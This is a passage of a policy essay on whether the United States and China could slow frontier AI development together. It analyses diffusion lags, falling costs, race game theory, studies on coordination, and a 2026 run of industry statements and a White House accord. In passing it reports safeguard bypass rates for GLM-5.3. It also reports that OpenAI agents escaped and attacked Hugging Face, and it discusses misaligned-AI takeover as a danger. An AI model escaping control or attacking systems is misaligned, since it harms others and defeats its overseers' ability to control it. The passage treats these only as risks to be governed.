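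It is hard to say whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's figures suggest that it is shrinking in cybersecurity, but Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch expects little narrowing in the next two or three years because export controls limit China's supply of chips.

Evidence about other countries is much more limited. In Epoch AI's data, Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored about 135, roughly the same as a Claude model from the previous October. OpenAI's best model at the time scored 147. One model with an uncertain score is weak evidence, but it suggests that in 2025 a company outside the two leading countries was closer to half a year behind than five years.

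### What falling costs do to the count

The expense of AI also keeps the number of actors small, for now. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

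Suppose that the cost of developing a system fell at the same rate. A system that costs one billion dollars today would cost ten million after a hundredfold fall, which would take

ln(100) / ln(13) ≈ 1.8 years.

Few organizations can spend a billion dollars on one AI system, but thousands can spend ten million, including universities, medium-sized companies and almost every government. Two countries could not keep track of all these organizations through a treaty.

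However, Roodman and Bye measured the cost of using a model, so applying their rate to the cost of developing one is an assumption, and probably too pessimistic. They suggest that part of the early fall in price happens because a company can charge a premium for a new ability only until competitors arrive, which has nothing to do with what the ability cost to create. A cheap model may also have been trained with the help of an expensive one that somebody had to pay to develop first.

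The rate isn't constant either. At first the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year, and two years later it falls 4.7-fold a year. The hundredfold fall would take 13 months if the faster rate held throughout, and three years if the slower one did. If development costs fell only threefold a year, it would take a little over four years. The uncertainty is large, but at any of these rates many more developers could afford to build today's most expensive systems before a ten-year agreement is half over.

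Those rates also come from a period when everyone was racing. A slowdown that limited new chips and research into better algorithms would remove some of the causes of the fall, but not all, since people would go on refining methods that are already public.

### Old capabilities and new ones

These lags and prices describe how soon someone can reproduce an existing capability. A slowdown, however, has to prevent the creation of systems more capable than any that exist when it begins, and nobody can measure the falling price of a score that no model has reached.

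Cybersecurity in 2026 illustrates the difference. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) described strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could attack six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that users had not yet received.

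No agreement about future models could take that ability back. Even before GLM-5.3, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies amounted to an admission that they could no longer keep such capabilities out of malicious hands. For people who mainly fear misuse, a slowdown comes too late for whatever the leading developers have already built and can help only with the next capability. Others mainly fear losing control of a system much smarter than humans, which nobody has built yet. For them, the spread of older models matters mostly because it prepares more developers to build such a system.

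Getting past the frontier is much harder than reaching it. Copying methods and training on a rival's outputs mainly help a follower catch up. To go further, it has to find new methods or use more compute, and Epoch judges that many of the most notable innovations have come from the companies with the most compute. If the leaders stopped, a follower would eventually run out of things to copy. A follower seven months behind would therefore not necessarily take the lead in the eighth month, although catching up would put it in a better position to try.

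The number of actors also depends on where the agreement sets its limit. A limit well below today's frontier would be safer, but it would apply to dozens of developers instead of a few. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It sets the limit this low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and better algorithms will keep making smaller runs more powerful. Many companies could already exceed that limit. DeepSeek used four times as much computation for R1, and OpenAI used about five times as much for an open-weight model in 2025. The AI newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models and describes the market for open ones as far more crowded.

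### How much time two countries could buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up, "likely in a couple of years".

The six-month figure agrees well with the measured lags. The figure of a couple of years is harder to check. Mistral's position in 2025 suggests it could be too long, at least for reaching the level at which the leaders stopped. But Mistral was following leaders who kept releasing better models, and a third country would have far less compute than either of the top two, since all other countries combined have received less than a fifth of the world's AI compute.

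Both figures also cover only the time to catch up with the old frontier, and the follower would still have to go beyond it. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much further superintelligence is, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. If the distance is short, the agreement provides only about two years. If superintelligence takes another five years of expensive research, a country with a few percent of the world's chips might never get there unaided, and the two powers would have a long time to notice the attempt.

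### Bringing in third countries

The United States and China could start recruiting other countries before any overtakes them. Scher and colleagues want the two to lead a coalition that expands over time to include as many countries as possible. They expect nearly all states to join, some reluctantly, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The coalition would respond to those that refuse with sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would disrupt the project.

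Much of this is plausible. Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, so they would give up little by signing, and a country that wanted to compete would need chips that only a few suppliers can make. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, also thinks it likely that every state able to host frontier development would sign. Finke points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that governments that regard AI as a danger to all of humanity would put pressure on the others.

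Smugglers do evade export controls, though. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia alone. An agreement would turn China from the main customer for smuggled chips into one of the enforcers, which should help a great deal, but less so if a few thousand chips were enough for a dangerous project.

Some countries are also too powerful to coerce. France, India and Russia have nuclear weapons, and threatening to disrupt a Russian data center would be risky. The United States might hesitate to sanction friends such as Britain or Israel, and China might hesitate to sanction Russia. Either could suspect the other of letting a friendly country do the forbidden work on its behalf, and an argument over a third country could then end the agreement between them.

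Other governments may object to the arrangement itself. The draft treaty makes the United States and China the initial members of the council that governs the coalition, so everyone else would be accepting limits from the two countries that had profited most from the technology. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could bargain, because the coalition could not control the supply of chips without them. Adding seats would make the arrangement fairer, but Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the rules, so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

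A country outside an agreement could also break it up well before reaching the frontier. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can justify leaving a treaty. Finke thinks a likely example is a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. He imagines a country that had been far behind acquiring enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starting to build a data center for them. The fastest construction of such a data center took about four months, so he recommends that parties give four months' notice before withdrawing, which would leave the others time to stay ahead of the newcomer. This assumes that the signatories can neither prevent nor foresee the build-up, but with good monitoring of chip sales they would probably learn of it before construction began.

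### How long the small number lasts

If the United States paused alone, the small-number argument would hold for about half a year. If the United States and China made an agreement that left everyone else free, a reasonable guess is that outsiders would reach the old frontier in two years, though the range of cost assumptions above allows anything from about one year to four. Passing the frontier would take longer, but nobody can estimate well how much longer.

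The two governments could lengthen this lag considerably, because they control much of what others learn from. The best open-weight models come from Chinese and American companies. If the agreement stopped those companies from publishing the weights of their strongest models, a developer in a third country would lose its easiest starting point. If they also restricted access to the models, it would have fewer outputs to train on. These restrictions would hurt businesses and researchers everywhere who rely on open models, and many governments would see them as an attempt to keep their countries dependent. They also wouldn't work on models that are already out, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

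Restrictions on chips and on research into better algorithms would also help, and for longer, because a follower needs both once it has nothing left to copy. They would have to cover third countries as well as the two signatories.

AI that speeds up AI research could keep the number of leading developers small or increase it. Epoch expects it to favor the companies with the most compute, because they can run more copies of the best models. But if a model good enough to do such research became available for download, countries with money and chips would need fewer talented researchers of their own, so a shortage of them would no longer hold those countries back.

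Waiting makes coordination harder. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments delay, the more likely it is that chips will spread and bottlenecks in their supply will ease. The same two governments might still lead in 2030, but they would have many more countries and companies to persuade or restrain.

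## What each country gains by racing or by holding back

The United States and China could keep other countries behind them for some years, but only if both want a slowdown. The objection's second premise is that neither ever will, because each gains by defecting whatever the other does. This holds in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt. In the Jean-Jacques Rousseau story that gives the stag hunt its name, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Because a share of a stag is worth more than a hare, a hunter stays if he trusts the others to stay and leaves if he doubts them.

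In Grace's toy game, the chance of destruction determined which of the two situations the players faced. A second example can also show how much trust each side would need in a stag hunt.

### A worked example

Suppose two countries are developing advanced AI. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 50. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 90 and the other gets 10. If both race, neither gains an advantage and each again gets 50, the average of an even chance of 90 or 10. But whether one country races or both do, a catastrophe happens with probability p and leaves each with −100 instead.

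A country that races alone has an expected payoff of 90(1 − p) − 100p, or 90 − 190p, where p is the probability of catastrophe. This is more than the 50 it would get from mutual restraint if p is below 40/190, or about 21 percent. If its rival races, a country can expect 50 − 150p by racing too or 10 − 110p by holding back. The difference is 40(1 − p), so racing is better unless catastrophe is certain.

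| One country's expected payoff | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races, rival holds back | 90 | 71 | 33 | 14 |
| It holds back, rival races | 10 | −1 | −23 | −34 |
| Both race | 50 | 35 | 5 | −10 |

When the risk is below 21 percent, racing always pays, even though both countries would do better if both held back. That is the prisoner's dilemma. Above 21 percent the game is a stag hunt. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

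q > 40(1 − p) / (150p).

At a 30 percent risk, a country needs to be more than 62 percent confident that its rival will hold back too. At a 40 percent risk, it needs only 40 percent confidence. So greater danger makes restraint more attractive and reduces the trust it requires. But trust still matters a great deal. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing AI firms that, when disaster risk is high relative to profits, would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will quit first. Verification therefore matters even to parties that sincerely want to stop.

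The payoffs are invented, and the 21 percent figure depends heavily on them. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives a general rule. If catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, both measured from mutual restraint, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk passes 1/(1 + k). In the example, catastrophe is a loss of 150 points and winning is a gain of 40, so k is 3.75 and the threshold is 21 percent. The threshold falls to 10 percent if k is 9, and to 1 percent if k is 99.

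A payoff of −100 is probably too mild for human extinction. At −1,000, the risk at which racing alone stops being the better choice falls below 4 percent. A smaller prize also lowers this threshold. If the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, with disaster still at −100, it is about 6 percent. How much a country would gain by winning matters as much as the probability of disaster, though arguments about the AI race usually focus on the probability.

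The prize could also be larger than in the example. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that getting superintelligence soon could decide whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The author replied that government leaders mostly don't think about life extension yet, although the heads of AI companies might.

### When one side doubts the danger

Now suppose the two governments disagree about the risk, with one putting it at 40 percent and the other at 10 percent. The skeptical government expects 71 from racing alone and only 50 from mutual restraint. If its rival races, it expects 35 from racing and −1 from holding back. It therefore races whatever its rival does. The worried government would hold back if it thought its rival was at least 40 percent likely to do the same. But it can predict that the skeptical government will race, so it races too,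 because it then expects −10 from racing and −34 from holding back. One skeptical government is therefore enough to start a race, even if the other thinks that race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

Both could still gain from a binding agreement. By its own estimates, the skeptic gets 50 if both hold back and 35 if both race. It would break an agreement based only on trust, but it should be willing to sign one under which any breach, including its own, would be caught and punished. Disagreement about the risk therefore makes enforcement more important.

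Persuasion could also help, but a small change of mind would achieve little. If the skeptic's estimate rose from 10 to 25 percent, the skeptic would be in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. Even then, it would hold back only if it was more than 80 percent sure that its rival would.

Two worried governments can also end up racing. Suppose both put the risk at 40 percent, but each thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other is a skeptic and will race. Each is then only 30 percent confident that the other will hold back, which is less than the 40 percent it needs. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety.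 If the perceived risks outweigh the advantage of being first, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The researchers expect incentives to favor acceleration until someone designs ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on, so a private conviction in Washington or Beijing does little to reassure the other government.

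### Whether AI is an arms race at all

Grace argued in Time in 2023 that an AI race differs from a classic arms race. In a classic arms race, both sides spend money on weapons and neither gains, but either could in theory get ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob, another member of the crowd, might sprint and would be clumsier, so it would be better to sprint first.

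She also listed things that could change the game, including how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. The worked example assumes that a second racer adds no danger. That seems to understate the value of holding back, because a country racing alone has less reason to cut corners than one with a rival close behind. Suppose one racer brings a 30 percent risk of catastrophe and two bring more. A country whose rival races gets −23 by holding back. If the joint risk is above 49 percent, it would get less than that by racing, so it should hold back whatever its rival does, and neither country would need an agreement to make holding back worthwhile.

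Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, an essay from April, that people can race without being in a situation that rewards racing. She is answering the objection that AI companies are visibly racing and say so. If chess champions play chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, the event isn't a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and their strategy is a mistake. She also imagines several cities, each hauling a huge wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities pull in their horses is a poor reason for a city to pull in the biggest one.

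It matters whether the incentives favor racing or the racers are mistaken, because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on everyone else and not trying to coordinate. Both justifications depend on the incentives favoring racing. If the racers are mistaken, someone might talk them out of it.

Grace's image of the wooden horse is a good argument against assuming that racing is in a country's interest, but it makes holding back alone look safer than it is. Soldiers hidden in a horse attack the city that let them in, so a city that refuses its own horse is safe. An AI that escaped human control in one country could harm every other country too. A government that holds back while its rival races therefore runs much of the same risk, and it also loses the benefits of winning if all goes well.

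Hunter Ash, who claims to be about as far from an AI safety advocate as possible, argues the opposite in a 2026 tweet that the LessWrong post quotes. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them unused as a deterrent, but on the safety advocates' own view, building a superintelligence amounts to using it. So a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds one and manages to control it. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

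The 50 percent figure is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The post also shows that the fear of losing, however great, can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. A country deciding whether to break a mutual pause compares winning, restraint and catastrophe, and losing to the rival isn't part of that comparison.

Ash still has a point, because the fear of losing increases the trust a country needs. Suppose the loser of the race gets −50 instead of 10, and two racers still have an even chance of winning, so each expects 20 if no catastrophe occurs. The game still changes at a 21 percent risk of catastrophe. But at a 30 percent risk, a country now needs to be 74 percent confident that its rival will hold back, rather than 62 percent.

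### What the winner would win

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the fullest case that racing is against a country's own interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every cognitive task. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant what advocates of racing believe: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate the world), that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that others are racing or likely to race.

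Their first argument is that racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit. They describe five dangers: a takeover by a misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war by a country that fears losing the race, a series of disruptions that brings down social institutions, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems under competitive pressure. Solving alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, would remove only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build.

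Racing also makes the technical problem harder. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, and these tests are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when it finds such an ability.

A country whose AI is only slightly better than its rival's may not be able to dominate that rival. It may need to be many steps ahead, and a lead that large is difficult to build because rivals can steal models, learn from their outputs, or sabotage data centers. The best-resourced state hackers could get through AI companies' current security. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, might create a large lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controls the result.

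They show the effect of each argument with a series of payoff tables, using numbers meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favor racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

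The paper's game starts as a prisoner's dilemma and ends as a stag hunt. The greater danger of racing doesn't make it a stag hunt by itself, because the paper lowers the payoff only when both countries race. That is an odd choice, since most of the dangers it describes would also threaten a country that raced alone. Lowering the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2 would have made the game a stag hunt immediately. The paper's last step is to raise the value of mutual restraint, on the ground that cooperation would reduce the risks and might reduce the chance of war. This step is weaker, because a reader who doubts that cooperation would work has no reason to accept it.

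Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on the hardest case, a rival that is certain to race no matter what. They consider it unrealistic because each country's choice influences the other's, and a country that starts racing convinces its rival that it must race too. They also argued in July 2025 that no real race was under way yet, pointing out that governments invested little in frontier AI, researchers moved freely between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were open-weight. Chinese companies still publish their models, but a year later employees of the leading American laboratories were describing intense pressure not to slow down alone. Even if the two were right about 2025, a government now deciding whether to hold back has to account for rivals that are already moving fast.

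A country could also try to deter its rival by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but are unsure whether it is wise. A threat to bomb data centers could lead to nuclear war, and sabotage can't undo improvements to algorithms or stop people from finding more.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion from premises that advocates of racing accept. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then racing to build it risks war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. They call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

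### Leaders and followers face different choices

The worked example treats the two countries as identical, but the United States has several times as much compute as China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this difference in a model of two states that each choose to race or pause. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper assumes a 15 percent chance that a winner who raced loses control. The outcome then depends on the gap between the two states, how much better it is to win than to lose, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with a safe victory.

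They find four possible situations. In one, both states pause whatever the other does, and in another, both race. In a third, which they call Trust, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause, as in a stag hunt. In the fourth, Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

Their formulas predict what two evenly matched states will do when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. From 1.6 to 8.9 times, they are in the Trust situation, and above that each pauses regardless of what the other does. If the uncertainty doubles, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less tempting when it may not bring victory.

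Now suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both countries made the same choice. If a catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as victory is good, the leader pauses and the follower races. This suggests that China, with fewer chips, could be harder to persuade to pause than the United States, even if it feared a catastrophe just as much.

In this model, a state that pauses can still win, because it keeps developing AI with perfect safety and loses only some speed. This is closer to slowing down than to halting, which helps explain why the leader is so willing to pause alone. A leader that stopped completely could not win while it waited, and would worry much more about a follower that kept going.

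Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as dangerous. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls of the American public and early government initiatives, such as Britain's 2023 AI summit. It shows that concern has spread, but the game depends on a president's own estimate of the risk, and official statements are only a rough guide to that.

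### What rivals know about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that knowing more about each other's AI only sometimes leads governments to race less. In its model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each starts with some level of capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety, which lowers its chance of winning. The winner then uses the technology and may cause a disaster that hurts both states equally.

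The paper compares three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. When both capabilities are public and one state is far ahead, the two may stop cutting corners, because a little extra speed wouldn't change the outcome. If they are almost level, a little extra speed could decide the race, so both may cut safety sharply.

If luck plays a large part in who wins, public information about each state's capability makes disaster less likely than private information does, but if the state that is slightly ahead nearly always wins, public information can make disaster more likely. It is safest, or at least no worse than private knowledge, for neither state to know its own capability, because then neither can tell whether taking a risk would help.

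Two Cold War examples show how accurate information about a rival could calm a race or start one. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union kept its missile program secret while Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information would have calmed that race. The space race started after the launch of Sputnik in 1957 gave the public accurate information about Soviet progress. The Soviet Union was only slightly ahead, as the United States had its own satellite in orbit four months later.

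It isn't obvious which example the United States and China resemble, because their shares of the world's compute are far apart but their best public models are only months apart. A government might relax if it looked at chip counts and speed up if it looked at test scores. If people are right that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI speeds up AI research, then openness between close rivals is dangerous without an agreement.

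This creates a problem for negotiators, because an agreement needs each side to reveal a good deal about its AI program. If the agreement then collapsed, each would know how close the other was. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't model an agreement, so their results are a reason to worry about a failed one, not to avoid talks.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

In the worked example, each country either races or holds back. Real governments would have to decide how much restraint is enough, without knowing how capable an AI system has to be before it becomes uncontrollable. Climate negotiators face similar uncertainty about tipping points, and economists have tested in the laboratory how such uncertainty affects cooperation.

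For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, to play a game in groups of ten for real money. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents and another ten at one euro. Every chip bought earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, a "catastrophe" cost each member €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

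Ten groups played each version of the game. When everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips to avoid the catastrophe, eight groups avoided it. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none did. These groups bought 77 chips on average, and only one bought enough to have any chance of success (7 percent). When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, again no group avoided the catastrophe.

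When players knew the threshold, 98 percent contributed at least what they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, 82 percent contributed less than they had pledged. Both groups that failed despite knowing the threshold did so because one member in each contributed far less than pledged.

Most of this follows from comparing a chip's cost with the loss it is expected to prevent. An expensive chip costs €1 and earns back 5 cents, so its net cost is 95 cents. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. Buying it is worthwhile if 15/R is greater than 0.95, so R must be less than about 15.8. If the range is wider, each player does better by leaving the last chips to others, and the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma.

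*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students. When the threshold was between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups bought enough to be certain of safety, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of safety. With a wider range, between 140 and 160 chips, every group failed.

AI resembles the game with the uncertain threshold. Nobody knows what amount of compute or level of ability is dangerous, and experts disagree by much more than a few percent. Having only a small number of countries involved doesn't help, because the calculation doesn't depend on the number of players. A government would be tempted to argue that one more training run is probably safe, and it would probably be right about each run until one crossed the threshold.

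But the dividing line does depend on the size of the loss. If the students had risked losing €150 instead of €15, the line would have been at about 158 chips, and cooperation could have survived even the range from 100 to 200. Extinction is a much greater loss than €150, so a government that took it seriously might hold back despite very wide uncertainty. Governments would also be giving up far more than a euro, and nobody has run the experiment with stakes that large. The students also made a single decision, whereas governments can watch each other for months and respond.

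*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes later experiments in which groups that faced an uncertain threshold cooperated less than groups that knew the threshold, but more than groups that had none.

Negotiators can't remove the uncertainty, but they can set a limit that everyone knows, such as a maximum size for training runs. Crossing that limit wouldn't automatically cause a catastrophe, so the other parties would have to punish violations. Barrett and Dannenberg draw the same lesson for climate policy and recommend penalties such as trade restrictions.

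### Leicht's objection

All of these models assume that there is an outcome both sides would prefer and that they need only find a way to reach it. Leicht rejects that assumption in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He thinks the countries' interests and beliefs conflict, which makes agreements before powerful AI arrives nearly impossible. He argues that many AI safety advocates mistakenly treat international governance as a coordination problem that a clever enough proposal could solve.

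He gives much the same reasons as Chatham House for why the two great powers would refuse, and he adds that smaller countries have too little leverage to compel them.

Governments also disagree about how important AI is. Leicht cites an American plan to sort countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips. He writes that countries that understood the stakes would have fought over their places, but India and the European Union barely did. Even if governments agreed today, each would change its mind as AI advanced. Treaty talks that began with deepfakes or jobs would have to start again once presidents saw AI as a matter of military power. He points to the EU's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation and nearly failed when AI became politically important.

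Like Chatham House, he therefore expects governments to act only in response to events such as an AI-enabled cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive. The resulting agreements would be narrow, and leaders would settle them in late-night crisis meetings. He wants policy researchers to prepare short, modular proposals that leaders could use in a crisis.

Much of this fits the worked example. If one government puts the risk at 10 percent and the other at 40, reassurance won't produce restraint, and a proposal that only helps them trust each other addresses the wrong problem. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as an objective fact that both states share, and they leave differing beliefs to future work. They give a good answer to people who think a moratorium must be against a state's interest, but it doesn't cover a state that thinks the danger is exaggerated.

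But countries with conflicting beliefs can still have compatible interests. By its own estimates, the skeptic in the example preferred mutual restraint to a mutual race, even at a 10 percent risk. Leicht would be right about interests if one side preferred a mutual race to mutual restraint. The LessWrong post calls this deadlock, and it can happen if a government sees little danger and either expects to win or thinks it has more to gain from winning than to lose from losing. An American government confident in its lead in compute might well think this way. In the example, a country with a 90 percent chance of winning a mutual race would have an expected payoff of 82 if there were no catastrophe. It would prefer the race to mutual restraint unless the risk of catastrophe was above about 18 percent.

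A government that keeps revising its view of AI may abandon an agreement it made last year, but it may also come to see a danger it used to dismiss. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments influence each other's beliefs, since a country that races confirms its rival's fears. Governments' own actions therefore partly create the incentives that Leicht describes.

Waiting for a crisis before making an agreement is reasonable for dangers such as cyberattacks, which would probably leave both governments intact and more willing to negotiate, but not for dangers where nobody could recover from the first crisis. Leicht accepts that agreements made after a crisis need preparation. The two governments could usefully work out in advance what each side could inspect and what would count as a breach, even if neither intended to sign anything until something had gone wrong.

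## Whether the leading companies could agree first

Frontier AI companies could try to slow down together before their governments agree on anything. In April, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* what was stopping them. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are all racing to build AI even though they warn that it endangers humanity.

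She asked whether a pause would really not happen if the four talked and decided they wanted one together. She also asked whether they could not get the other necessary people to cooperate, or work out how to verify and police a pause. One of those people is China's leader, and she doubted that nobody had his phone number, that he would refuse to talk, or that they had nothing he wanted. She pointed out that the four are rich and persuasive, and that one of them has won a world team championship at Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal. To her, they did not seem to be trying very hard.

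### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' July statement, asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research themselves. It did not ask for a slowdown itself. The website listed 1,171 signatories just after the release, and press reports soon put the number above 1,200.

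Senior signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. He also wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms for coordination before the government got involved.

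Common knowledge that others are willing to cooperate helps in a stag hunt, where each player does best by cooperating only if the others do too. But employees can't commit their employers to a slowdown. Meta's chief executive rejected a coordinated slowdown within two months after Meta AI's chief scientist signed.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

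His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't limit how fast it develops AI.

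*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that these embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Rivals can see when a company releases a model but not what it is training, so they have little reason to believe a promise to slow down unless somebody inside can confirm it. OpenAI has made the same commitment as Anthropic.

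Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call the same day. Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work. He had already proposed an industry-funded standards body, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Musk had suggested that competitors spend a week or two reviewing each other's new models, since they have the skill to find problems and an incentive to report them.

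Others objected. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each company should make its own technology safe, and that legal liability already gave it a reason to do so. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said new laws were unnecessary because market forces were enough. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of organizations to control it.

### The White House Accord

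On September 29, Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the six as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

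1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that it does not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

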